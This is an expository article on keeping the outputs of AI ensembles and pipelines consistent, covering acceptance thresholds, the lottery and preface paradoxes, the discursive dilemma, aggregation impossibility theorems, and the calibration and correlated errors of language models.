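# Consistency of Well-Supported Outputs in Ensembles and Pipelines

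## What components produce and what consistency requires

Many AI systems have several parts. A company may put one question to three language models and combine their answers, or use one program to turn speech into text and another to act on the text. Each part's output can be well supported even when the system as a whole contradicts itself or does something that none of its parts would have recommended.

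Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since built a theory of it. Most of that theory concerns committees and expert panels, but it requires few assumptions about who or what does the judging. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) include among its applications juries, animals choosing a nest site, and systems that combine the outputs of several AI agents.

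### Ensembles and pipelines

The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines compound AI systems as systems that tackle a task with several interacting components. A component is a model, program or module whose output the larger system uses.

In an ensemble, several components answer the same question, and an aggregation rule turns their answers into one output. Council, a mode of Microsoft's workplace research assistant Researcher, is an example. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes how Council gives the user's question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model at the same time. Each writes a complete report. A further model then reads both and summarises where they agree, where they diverge and what each one found alone. According to Microsoft's instructions for users, the full reports stay available,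 so a reader can check the summary against them. Council is a cautious ensemble because its summary can record a conflict between the reports without resolving it, which a system that must return a single answer can't do.

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, sorts ensembles by when they combine models. Some choose a suitable model before any model answers. Some merge the models' partial outputs during generation. The rest combine complete answers, as Council does, and one component's finished answer can contradict another's only in this last group.

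In a pipeline, one component's output becomes the next component's input at a point called a hand-off. Voice assistants are often pipelines. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes one with three stages: a recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, an agent (a language model that can also call other programs) works out a reply, and a generator turns the reply into speech. Developers can inspect the text between stages and replace any stage. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" when the caller said "fifty", the agent may have excellent grounds for its reply, since the transcript is its only evidence, but the reply is still wrong.

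Many systems mix the two arrangements. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a system as a directed graph without loops, where each node is a module and each arrow carries one module's output to another. A chain of arrows is a pipeline. Several modules that receive the same question and send their answers to a common module form an ensemble.

### Forms of output and their support

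A component asked whether a parcel will arrive on Friday may answer yes or no, or give a probability, such as 0.8. It may return a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as "Thursday, Friday or Saturday, with 95% probability". Or it may take an action, such as telling the customer to stay at home.

The form of the outputs limits how a system can combine them. Dietrich and List point out that an average requires numbers on a meaningful scale and a median requires only values that have an order, while picking the most frequent answer works for anything, including nest sites. Combining estimates of a single quantity can give very good results. When around 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, the median guess, 1207 pounds, was within 9 pounds of the true weight. Consistency was not an issue there because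 the crowd estimated only one quantity, but it becomes an issue when outputs constrain one another.

An output is well supported if it is probable given the evidence its component had. A well-supported output can still be false, and opposite outputs can both be well supported if their components had different evidence. For example, a model with the courier's tracking data may rightly assign a probability of 0.9 to delivery on Friday, while another with only the storm warnings rightly assigns 0.2.

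To get from a probability to a plain yes, a component needs a rule. Genin, in *Full & Partial Belief*, discusses the two obvious candidates, which are to demand the maximal probability or to demand one above some threshold, and finds formidable problems with both. Dietrich (2022), in *Categorical Versus Graded Beliefs*, objects to the demand for certainty that hardly anything would ever pass it. The alternative is an acceptance threshold $t$: a component with evidence $E$ treats a statement $A$ as true exactly when

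$$\Pr(A \mid E) > t.$$

This rule has a cost of its own, the lottery paradox, in which a component accepts many probable statements that cannot all be true.

Actions are neither true nor false, so their support has to come from statements. For example, telling the customer to stay at home makes sense if the parcel will probably come, and how probable that must be depends on how bad it would be for the customer to waste a day.

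### Consistency, closure and coherence

Statements are consistent if they can all be true together. In Genin's formal version, a set of propositions is consistent if there is at least one possible world in which every member is true. "The parcel first arrives on Friday" and "the parcel first arrives on Thursday" are inconsistent.

Checking statements two at a time can miss an inconsistency. An example about the year 2050 from Dietrich and List yields three statements: greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration; if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free; the Arctic Ocean will not be ice-free. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. An inconsistent set like this, which becomes consistent if any one statement is removed, is called minimally inconsistent. If three components each supply one of the statements, pairwise comparisons will find no conflict even though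 the three outputs cannot all be true.

Deductive closure requires that whoever accepts some statements also accepts what follows from them. A component that accepts "all parcels from Lyon are late" and "this parcel comes from Lyon" must then accept "this parcel is late". If it neither accepts nor rejects the last statement, it breaks closure without contradicting itself. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, mentions that groups could avoid inconsistency this way, by refusing to draw out the implications of their views, but sets the option aside. A system that gives up closure altogether can no longer rely on reasoning from what it has accepted. Keeping closure is also a problem if the system contradicts itself, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and the system would have to accept them all.

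Coherence is the counterpart of consistency for probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example of incoherence, in which a person assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation, so the two sum to 1.02 instead of 1. If the person will also pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns a dollar if it wins, they spend $1.02 on the two bets. Exactly one bet wins, so they get $1 back and lose 2 cents whether or not the statement is true. The same incoherence can arise between components if one model assigns 0.51 to a statement and another assigns 0.51 to its negation, even though neither probability is incoherent by itself.

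### Calibration and shared errors

A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with each other, and calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, claims a calibrated forecaster makes at 70% come true 70% of the time. Someone in a desert who forecasts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but badly calibrated, because it rarely rains there.

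The gap between a model's stated probabilities and its success rate can be very large. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to put a probability on each. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the mean stated probability was 0.617. The model solved nine, a rate of 0.103. A system with an acceptance threshold just below 0.8 would have accepted "the model will solve this" for nine of the problems, and been correct for three of them. Selecting problems the model rates highly favours those it overrates, which probably explains some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The stated probabilities were still informative, since a randomly chosen success had a higher one than a randomly chosen failure about 71%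 of the time.

Calibration also varies with the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. A developer also cannot infer calibration from accuracy, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. A stated confidence of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that an output is well supported until someone has compared the component's stated confidence with outcomes on similar tasks.

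When a system has several components, it also matters whether they fail together. Their errors are independent if a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by another, and positively correlated if it raises that chance. Two models that each err on 10% of questions are both wrong on 1% of them if their errors are independent, and on 10% if one model is a copy of the other.

Separate language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With three wrong options per question, random choice would give one third, but the average across 71 models was about 60%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*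 (2026), models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that share mistakes contradict each other less often, which makes an ensemble look more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Three failures

Components may contradict one another, as when one Council report describes a market as growing and the other describes it as shrinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for an AI system that has to merge information from sensors, databases and experts. At least one of the conflicting outputs must be false, but every component may have handled its evidence correctly.

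A system's combined output may contradict itself even when each component's output is consistent. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and who agree that GDP is the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates satisfy this equation, but the medians, taken separately for each quantity, do not. The medians are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion.

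Finally, a system may act on a conclusion that no component endorses. A component endorses a conclusion if its own output alone would lead it to accept the conclusion or choose the action. The system may do this even when its combined output is consistent. Pettit warns that a group that insists on reasoning consistently may endorse a conclusion that a majority of its members, "perhaps even all of them", reject.

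A system is sometimes right to act on a conclusion that none of its components produced. Suppose one component outputs that a patient takes a certain drug, another that the patient has kidney disease, and a third that the drug is dangerous in kidney disease. No component would issue a warning on its own, but the system should issue one by combining their outputs. Pooling evidence in this way is a major reason people build such systems.

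The case is harder when every component has considered the conclusion and rejected it. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that when the members of a human group are deciding about their own interests, a procedure that overrides their unanimous verdict is very hard to justify. Unanimity loses this force, Nehring argues, when the members share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. The models in a checking system presumably have no interests in the result that the system must respect, so for them the dispute is mostly about whether their joint rejection of the conclusion is stronger evidence than their support for the premises.

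### The software-update example

Three models judge whether a company should release a software update. The decision rests on three premises: the update fixes the fault (P), it breaks nothing else (Q), and it is reversible, so the company can undo it (S). The conclusion is that the company should release the update (R). The release rule makes R true exactly when all three premises hold:

$$R \leftrightarrow (P \wedge Q \wedge S).$$

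Model A detected that the installer overwrites old settings, so it rejects S. Model B detected a failed test of the login page, so it rejects Q. Model C can still reproduce the original fault on one type of machine, so it rejects P. Each model accepts the other two premises.

| | P: fixes the fault | Q: breaks nothing else | S: is reversible | R: release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
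| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row satisfies the release rule, and no model endorses the release. The same pattern appears in Nehring's main example, where three judges each reject a different condition for awarding damages, and in Pettit's case of three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for safety equipment. The table records only verdicts, so a No could stand for a probability of 0.45 or 0.02. A majority vote on each column would accept P, Q and S and reject R.

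## Accepting every output that is probable enough

A single model can accept the same inconsistent claims as the majority did in the software-update example. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three cases in which exactly one premise is false. It then assigns 2/3 to each of P, Q and S, but 0 to R, since R requires all three. With an acceptance threshold of 0.6, the model accepts that the update fixes the fault, breaks nothing else and is reversible, and it also accepts that the company should not release it. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, use an example with this structure to show how close the problem is to majority voting, with the possibilities to which a model assigns probability taking the place of voters.

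Philosophers call the idea behind acceptance thresholds the Lockean thesis. As Douven explains in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, it conflicts with two principles that seem equally plausible. One is that if two statements are each rational to believe, so is their conjunction, the statement that both are true. The other is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

### The lottery and the preface

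The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in 1961. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) reproduces a version from 1970. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If a high probability is ever enough for acceptance, it is enough here, so we should accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If we may also accept the conjunction of whatever we accept, we must accept that no ticket will win, which contradicts our knowledge that one will.

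Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected the conjunction principle, calling the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". Without the principle, a person accepts of each of the million tickets that it will lose, and also accepts that one ticket will win, but never has to accept a single statement that contradicts itself.

David Makinson, then a graduate student who did not know Kyburg's work, found a similar problem in the preface of a mathematics textbook, whose author took responsibility for the errors "to be found herein". In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines a writer who believes each statement $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes that at least one of these statements is false. The writer has good grounds for each of these $n+1$ beliefs, but they cannot all be true.

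Makinson's tentative solution was to separate the claim that each belief is rational from the claim that the set of beliefs is rational. The example supports only the first claim. Makinson admitted the perhaps unwelcome implication that the writer would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, even though nothing is wrong with any of them individually.

The two paradoxes differ in ways that matter for a repair. The rules of the lottery guarantee that one of the statements about tickets is false. In the preface paradox, the writer expects errors only because of experience, and the book could contain none. The preface paradox also needs no numbers, so it would remain even if we stopped measuring belief by probability.

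The tickets are interchangeable, so there is no reason to drop one statement about a ticket and keep another. Accepting none of these statements until the draw avoids the problem, but Makinson points out that someone who suspends judgement may fail to warn a friend who is spending far too much on tickets. The writer has more options, but each has a drawback. Denying that the book contains errors would be overconfident, and deleting enough statements to be safe would leave a very slim book. Checking everything again takes time and finds fewer errors with each round.

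A program that extracts data from documents is more like the writer than like the ticket holder. It has separate evidence for each item it extracts, and its developers know from past documents that it makes mistakes.

### How uncertainty adds up

Let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be outputs that each have probability at least $t$. Each is false with probability at most $1-t$. The probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of these error probabilities, since the sum counts every way of going wrong at least once. Therefore

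$$\Pr(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \;\geq\; 1 - k(1-t).$$

Makinson traces the idea of adding up improbabilities to George Boole in 1854 and gives an exact version for two statements. The probability that at least one is false equals the sum of their error probabilities minus the probability that both are false. The risk of error from combining statements is therefore greatest when they are never false together.

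Consider a component that reads 20 fields from an invoice and gets each one right with probability 0.95. The probability that the whole invoice is right is guaranteed only to be at least $1 - 20 \times 0.05 = 0$. It is 0 if every invoice has exactly one wrong field and each field is wrong equally often, as in a lottery with 20 tickets. If the errors are independent, the probability is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If all the errors fall on the same invoices, perhaps because 5% of the scans are unreadable, the probability is 0.95. All three cases average one wrong field per invoice, so the same accuracy per field is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 95% of invoices being entirely right.

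| Number of fields | Guarantee at 0.95 each | Independent errors at 0.95 each | Guarantee at 0.99 each | Independent errors at 0.99 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.37 |

When errors are rare, the guarantee is almost as good as the figure for independent errors. To be sure that at least 95% of invoices are entirely right, a developer needs a probability of 0.9975 per field. If the developer knew that the errors were independent, about 0.9974 would be enough.

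Closure fails with far fewer fields than it takes for the component to contradict itself. Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.9 and the errors are independent. With three fields at 0.95, the component accepts each reading but not their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.857. It contradicts itself only when there are at least 45 fields. The statement "at least one reading is wrong" then also passes 0.9, so the component accepts every reading and also accepts that at least one is wrong, like Makinson's writer.

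Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, shows that if a book has at least 100 claims, its writer can be more than 99% sure of each claim and more than 99% sure that the book contains a false one, without violating the probability axioms. The figure of 100 is again for the worst case. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of exactly 0.99, the book needs at least 459 claims for the writer to be that sure it contains a false one.

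### A threshold high enough to prevent contradiction

The same addition shows how to choose a threshold that prevents contradictions. Suppose that no minimally inconsistent set among the statements a component judges has more than $k$ members, and that the component accepts a statement $A$ only if

$$\Pr(A) > \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Then the statements it accepts are always consistent. Suppose they were not. They would include a minimally inconsistent set of $m$ statements, where $m \leq k$. At least one of these statements is false in every possible case, so their error probabilities must add up to at least 1. But each error probability is below $1/k$, so $m$ of them add up to less than 1, which is a contradiction. Dietrich and List prove this result and credit Easwaran and Branden Fitelson with proving a version of it independently.

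The number $k$ roughly measures how tightly the statements constrain one another. If a component judges only one statement and its negation, $k$ is 2 and any threshold from 1/2 up is safe. In the software-update example, the largest minimally inconsistent set consists of P, Q, S and the denial of R, so $k$ is 4 and the component needs a threshold of 0.75. A threshold of 0.6 isn't enough even if the premises are independent. If each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that all three hold is only 0.343. The component would then accept P, Q and S along with the denial of R, which has a probability of 0.657.

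No lower threshold guarantees consistency. If a set of $k$ statements is minimally inconsistent, dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent, so for each statement there is a possible situation in which it alone is false. A component that assigns probability $1/k$ to each of these $k$ situations assigns $(k-1)/k$ to every statement, and with any lower threshold it would accept them all.

A component that uses the safe threshold may accept very little. For the invoice, the 20 readings together with "at least one reading is wrong" form a minimally inconsistent set of 21 statements, so the safe threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. Each reading has a probability of 0.95, which means the component would accept none of them. For a book with a thousand claims, the threshold would be about 0.999.

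A developer may also not know $k$, since it depends on every logical connection between the statements. A fixed threshold still gives a partial guarantee. If the component accepts only statements with probability above 0.95, no set of 20 or fewer accepted statements can be contradictory. Dietrich and List suggest that this may be good enough, because a contradiction that takes many statements to produce is less blatant than one between two.

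A high threshold doesn't restore closure. If the three premises of the software update are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, a component with a threshold of 0.75 accepts them all. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.512, so the component neither accepts nor rejects the release.

The proof also assumes that all the probabilities belong to one coherent assignment, which is a serious limitation for systems with several components. One of the two parcel models gave delivery on Friday a probability of 0.9, while the other gave it 0.2, and so gave its negation 0.8. Any threshold below 0.8 accepts both statements, although $k$ is only 2. A developer therefore cannot make an ensemble consistent by applying the formula to each component separately. Poor calibration does not affect the proof. A coherent component that is far too confident will accept many false statements without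 contradicting itself.

### Why judging each statement separately fails

Thresholds are only one way to get from probabilities to accepted statements, and a cleverer rule might seem able to keep closure as well. Dietrich and List show that hardly any rule can if it judges each statement by its own probability alone. Their first theorem concerns four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every coherent assignment of probabilities.
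- Consistency and completeness: the accepted statements are consistent and, for every statement under consideration, include either it or its negation.
- Propositionwise independence: whether the rule accepts a statement depends only on the probability of that statement.
- Certainty preservation: if every statement has probability 0 or 1, the rule accepts exactly those with probability 1.

No rule satisfies all four when the statements form what Dietrich and List call a non-trivial algebra. Such a set contains the negation of every statement in it and the conjunction of every two, and it has more than one pair of a statement and its negation that could each be true or false. The proof uses a theorem about voting that also implies Kenneth Arrow's result that no perfect voting method exists.

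It can be rational to have no opinion on some questions, so completeness is the obvious condition to drop. If we replace it with closure, the one remaining rule is to accept a statement only when its probability is 1.

The reason is easy to see for a rule that considers only a statement's probability. If the rule accepts statements with a probability of 0.95, it accepts two such statements whose errors never coincide. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.90, and closure requires the component to accept it. The component must then accept every statement with a probability of 0.90. Two of those can have a conjunction with a probability of 0.80, and repeating the step leads to 0.60 and then 0.20. The component must now accept both a statement with a probability of 0.20 and its negation, which has a probability of 0.80. The theorem also covers rules that set a different standard for each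 statement.

*The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2019) shows that the problem remains even if probabilities only limit what to accept, so that several sets of accepted statements are permissible. It proves that five conditions are incompatible. The conditions again allow every coherent assignment of probabilities, and they permit only consistent and closed sets of accepted statements. A probability of 1 must require acceptance, and in at least one case a lower probability must require it too. Under the last condition, locality, whether a component must accept a statement depends only on that statement's own probability.

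Dietrich and List blame locality because they find the other conditions undemanding, whereas statements often bear on one another. Their argument is persuasive where a system will use its accepted statements together. For example, whether it is safe to accept a twentieth reading depends on how many others the system will combine with it. But locality also has practical advantages that are easy to underrate. With a local rule, a system can decide on each output as it arrives, and an engineer can explain any decision by pointing to one number.

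The theorems also apply only when there are logical connections between the statements. If there are none, any threshold of 1/2 or higher keeps the accepted statements consistent and closed. For example, twenty invoice fields that don't constrain one another cause no problem unless the system also has to judge a statement about several of them, such as "the whole invoice is right".

Dietrich and List call a rule holistic if its acceptance of a statement can depend on the probabilities of other statements. One of their proposals applies the threshold to the whole set of accepted statements. A component may accept a set if the conjunction of its members has a probability above some fixed value and the set contains everything that follows from its members and what is already certain. Such a set is always consistent, because the conjunction of an inconsistent set has probability 0.

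Suppose the fixed value is 0.9 and the invoice component has to choose which of its 20 independent readings to accept. It may accept any two, since the probability that both are correct is 0.9025, but not three. The rule doesn't determine which of the 190 possible pairs to accept. Lowering the value to 0.3 would let the component accept all 20 readings, but it would then accept invoices that are more likely than not to contain an error.

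Another holistic approach is to apply a threshold only to the premises and derive everything else from them. This guarantees closure, but it can lead a model to accept a conclusion to which it assigns probability 0. The model from the start of this section would accept P, Q and S, each with probability 2/3, and then make this error by deriving that the company should release the update.

### Replies and their costs

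Kyburg responded by keeping the threshold and giving up closure. How much that loss matters depends on how the outputs are used. If 20 clerks each use one field of an invoice, nobody needs the conjunction. But a tax bill calculated from all 20 fields depends on their conjunction, so accepting each field individually is no basis for relying on the bill.

As a compromise, Makinson proposes treating conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like image compression that loses some detail each time. A component may combine statements as long as it tracks the uncertainty that builds up. For instance, if 50 statements each have a probability of 0.999, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.95. Makinson contrasts this with an approach that has attracted some computer scientists working on AI, in which a program treats an accepted conclusion as certain until it has to withdraw it. This keeps the bookkeeping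 simple, but the lottery paradox returns if the program may combine its conclusions freely. Makinson would tolerate a known inconsistency if it takes a large number of statements to produce and removing it would have serious drawbacks.

Hannes Leitgeb keeps both consistency and closure by letting the threshold vary. In the version that Dietrich and List describe, a statement is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 when the component learns anything consistent with it. The component picks a stable statement and uses its probability as the threshold. In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability falls to 1/2 if the component learns that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2. No other uncertain statement about the lottery is stable, so the component accepts none of them and avoids the paradox.

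If the invoice's 20 fields are independent and each reading has a 0.99 probability of being right, stability lets the component accept the whole invoice. "All 20 readings are right" has a probability of about 0.82, and no information consistent with it could lower that figure. At 0.95 per field, a component that distinguishes every possible pattern of right and wrong readings can accept only one uncertain statement, that at least one reading is right. Yet if it considered a single field and ignored the rest, it could accept that reading at 0.95. What it accepts therefore depends on which questions it considers together, which Leitgeb acknowledges as "a strong form of sensitivity of belief to context". Adding a field to a form can make the component withdraw its other answers, even though the evidence for them is the same.

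Philosophers have traditionally required beliefs to be consistent, as Fitelson notes in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*. Easwaran and Fitelson ask for something weaker. In Easwaran's version, a person gains $R$ for each true belief and loses $W$ for each false one. A set of beliefs is defective if some other set would score at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Easwaran calls sets without this defect strongly coherent, using "coherent" in a different sense from the probabilistic one.

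With these scores, accepting a statement of probability $p$ is worthwhile on average when $pR > (1-p)W$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{W}{R+W}.$$

If a true belief gains $R$ points and a false one loses $9R$, the threshold is 0.9. In a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has 19 true beliefs and one false one whichever ticket wins, for a score of $19R - 9R = 10R$. Someone who accepts nothing about the tickets scores 0. The first person is certain to have a false belief but still scores higher in every possible situation. Believing both a statement and its negation always scores $R - 9R = -8R$, so believing neither is better. The requirement therefore allows the beliefs in the lottery and preface paradoxes but excludes a direct contradiction.

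This is a good defence of accepting many probable statements, but it relies on scoring each belief separately and adding up the scores. Easwaran concedes that several of the framework's assumptions are somewhat implausible. For a system that reasons from its accepted statements, additive scoring is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because a single false reading can spoil a calculation that uses all 20, while the score counts it as one mistake against 19 successes.

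The remaining option is to keep the probabilities and accept nothing. This avoids the paradox because the writer can coherently be very confident of each claim and also very confident that the book contains an error. Easwaran objects that it is unclear what such degrees of belief are, why they should obey the probability axioms, and whether they can be as precise as the theory assumes. A program that outputs numbers avoids some of these worries, but its numbers may still violate the axioms. It may also have to give a plain answer when a form requires one, although a system that only has to choose an action can sometimes use the probabilities directly.

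Keeping all the relevant probabilities is also hard, because 20 readings can be right or wrong in $2^{20}$ patterns, more than a million, and a complete description gives a probability for each. A component that outputs only one probability per field leaves out how the errors depend on one another. If each of the 20 probabilities is 0.95, the next component can calculate only that the probability of a fully correct invoice is between 0 and 0.95.

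## Voting on each statement separately

In the software-update example, each premise passes a majority vote two to one, but the release fails three to none. The ensemble's verdicts therefore violate the release rule, although each model's own verdicts satisfy it.

This happens because a different pair of models supports each premise, and no model belongs to all three pairs. With only two premises, the two majorities would share at least one model, and that model would accept the conclusion. The other models could still outvote it, so two premises are enough for a contradiction. But at least three premises are needed for every model to reject a conclusion whose premises all pass.

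### From courts to a general theorem

The courts that Kornhauser and Sager studied face the two-premise version. A defendant is liable for breach of contract exactly when the alleged contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each premise wins a majority, which makes the defendant liable, but a direct vote on liability goes two to one against it. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992, though List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921.

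Pettit saw a wider problem in what legal scholars had treated as a choice between two ways of running a court. This problem, the discursive dilemma, affects any group that votes on connected questions, whether or not a legal doctrine connects them. The votes can also take place at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit how it can vote consistently. An ensemble that stores its verdicts and relies on them later is constrained in the same way.

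List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose two or more voters judge P, Q, the conjunction $P \wedge Q$ and its negation. No aggregation rule then satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of votes in which each voter's judgments are consistent, deductively closed and complete, with no statement left undecided.
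- Collective rationality: the result is also consistent, closed and complete.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange their judgments.
- Systematicity: the result for each statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same standard applies to every statement.

The proof uses the fact that anonymity and systematicity together imply that two statements with equally many votes must get the same result. If the number of voters is even, half of them can accept $P \wedge Q$ and the other half its negation. The rule must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

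Suppose one of three voters accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Then P, Q and $\neg(P \wedge Q)$ have two votes each. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three also leads to a contradiction, because completeness then requires the rule to accept $\neg P$, $\neg Q$ and $P \wedge Q$. The argument extends to any larger odd number of voters by adding pairs in which one voter accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three statements.

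Giving up anonymity helps very little. According to List, later work showed that for sets of statements like those in the software-update example, the only remaining rules are to always copy one fixed voter or to always assert the opposite of what that voter accepts. If an ensemble always copies model A, models B and C have no effect on its output.

A rule can meet just one of systematicity's two demands by judging each statement only on the votes for that statement, while setting a higher standard for "yes" than for "no". *Classification aggregation* (2026) states that if a conclusion is the conjunction of its premises and such a rule always follows a unanimous vote, the rule must accept a statement when every member of some fixed group accepts it and reject it otherwise. With all three models in the group, the ensemble rejects P, Q, S and R, which is consistent. But it then asserts, on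 model C's vote alone, that the update does not fix the fault. Developers who tolerate an occasional contradiction are still constrained, because Filmus and colleagues proved an approximate version of the theorem for rules that are nearly always consistent, with error bounds that do not depend on the number of voters.

### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the statements include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more. Suppose the voters are split into three equal groups, and each group rejects a different member of this set and accepts the rest. Every voter is consistent, because removing any member from a minimally inconsistent set makes it consistent. But each member has the support of at least two thirds of the voters, so majority voting accepts the whole inconsistent set.

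If no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, majority voting among consistent voters always gives a consistent result. An inconsistent result would have to contain two statements that contradict each other, each accepted by a majority. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter would have accepted both statements, which a consistent voter cannot do.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives an equivalent test that a developer can apply to written rules. Majority voting is safe exactly when the rules are equivalent to a list of "either this or that" conditions with at most two parts each. Half of the release rule passes this test. "No release unless the update fixes the fault" means "either no release or P", which has two parts, and the same goes for Q and S. The other half requires a release if all three premises hold.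 It means "not P, or not Q, or not S, or R", which has four parts and makes the contradiction possible. If the company treated the premises as necessary but not sufficient for a release, the models could accept all three and still reject the release without inconsistency.

The oldest example of the problem comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for elections in 1785. Suppose three models rank three drafts, X, Y and Z, and the ensemble takes a majority vote on each pair.

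| Ranking, best first | X is better than Y | Y is better than Z | Z is better than X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1: X, Y, Z | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 2: Y, Z, X | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model 3: Z, X, Y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each model ranks the drafts consistently, but the majority verdicts form a cycle, so every draft loses to some other draft. The three statements at the top of the table are a minimally inconsistent set because any two of them fit into a ranking but all three do not. This inconsistency arises even though none of the statements is a premise or a conclusion. A developer who uses several models to pick the best of three or more answers by pairwise comparison runs the same risk as one who has models vote on the conditions for a release.

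### Shares of votes and probabilities

The single model in the previous section gave three cases equal probability. Models A, B and C each treat a different one of those cases as true, so the share of models voting for a statement equals the probability that the single model gave it.

In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn use this parallel to transfer a theorem from one problem to the other. They treat each voter as a possible world and give all voters equal weight. The share of voters who accept a statement then behaves exactly like a probability. Majority voting corresponds to an acceptance threshold of 1/2, and unanimity to a threshold of 1.

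Douven and Romeijn transfer a theorem by Douven and Williamson that covers rules that violate independence, the requirement that whether a rule accepts a statement depend only on the votes on that statement. An example is a rule that accepts a majority view only if no other majorities undermine it. The rule may be arbitrarily complicated, provided it ignores what the statements mean and the order in which they come up. Suppose such a rule accepts P, which A and B voted for and C voted against. Swapping A and C makes the supporters B and C, who voted for S, and swapping B and C instead makes them A and C, who voted for Q. A rule that uses only formal features must treat these statements alike, so it must accept all three. If it also accepts the conjunction of the statements it accepts, it must accept $P \wedge Q \wedge S$, which no one voted for. Douven and Romeijn conclude that when every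 two voters disagree about something, a rule of this type can avoid contradiction only by requiring unanimity.

The parallel is weaker at one point. The proof treats a statement that gets no votes like a statement that is true in no possible world, which is a contradiction. But P, Q and S could all be true even though no model accepts all three, since A, B and C may each have made a different mistake. The single model from the previous section has ruled out the release by its own judgment, whereas all three models could still be wrong after a vote of three to none. Formal rules also ignore information that a developer usually has, such as which statements are the reasons for which. Repairs such as voting only on the premises use this information.

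### Requiring more than a majority

The safe threshold for probabilities also works for votes. An ensemble of consistent voters cannot contradict itself if it accepts a statement only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of them accept it, where $k$ is again the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. The earlier proof carries over, with dissenting voters in place of error probabilities. If the ensemble accepted every member of a minimally inconsistent set, fewer than $1/k$ of the voters would reject each member, so at least one voter would accept the whole set and therefore be inconsistent.

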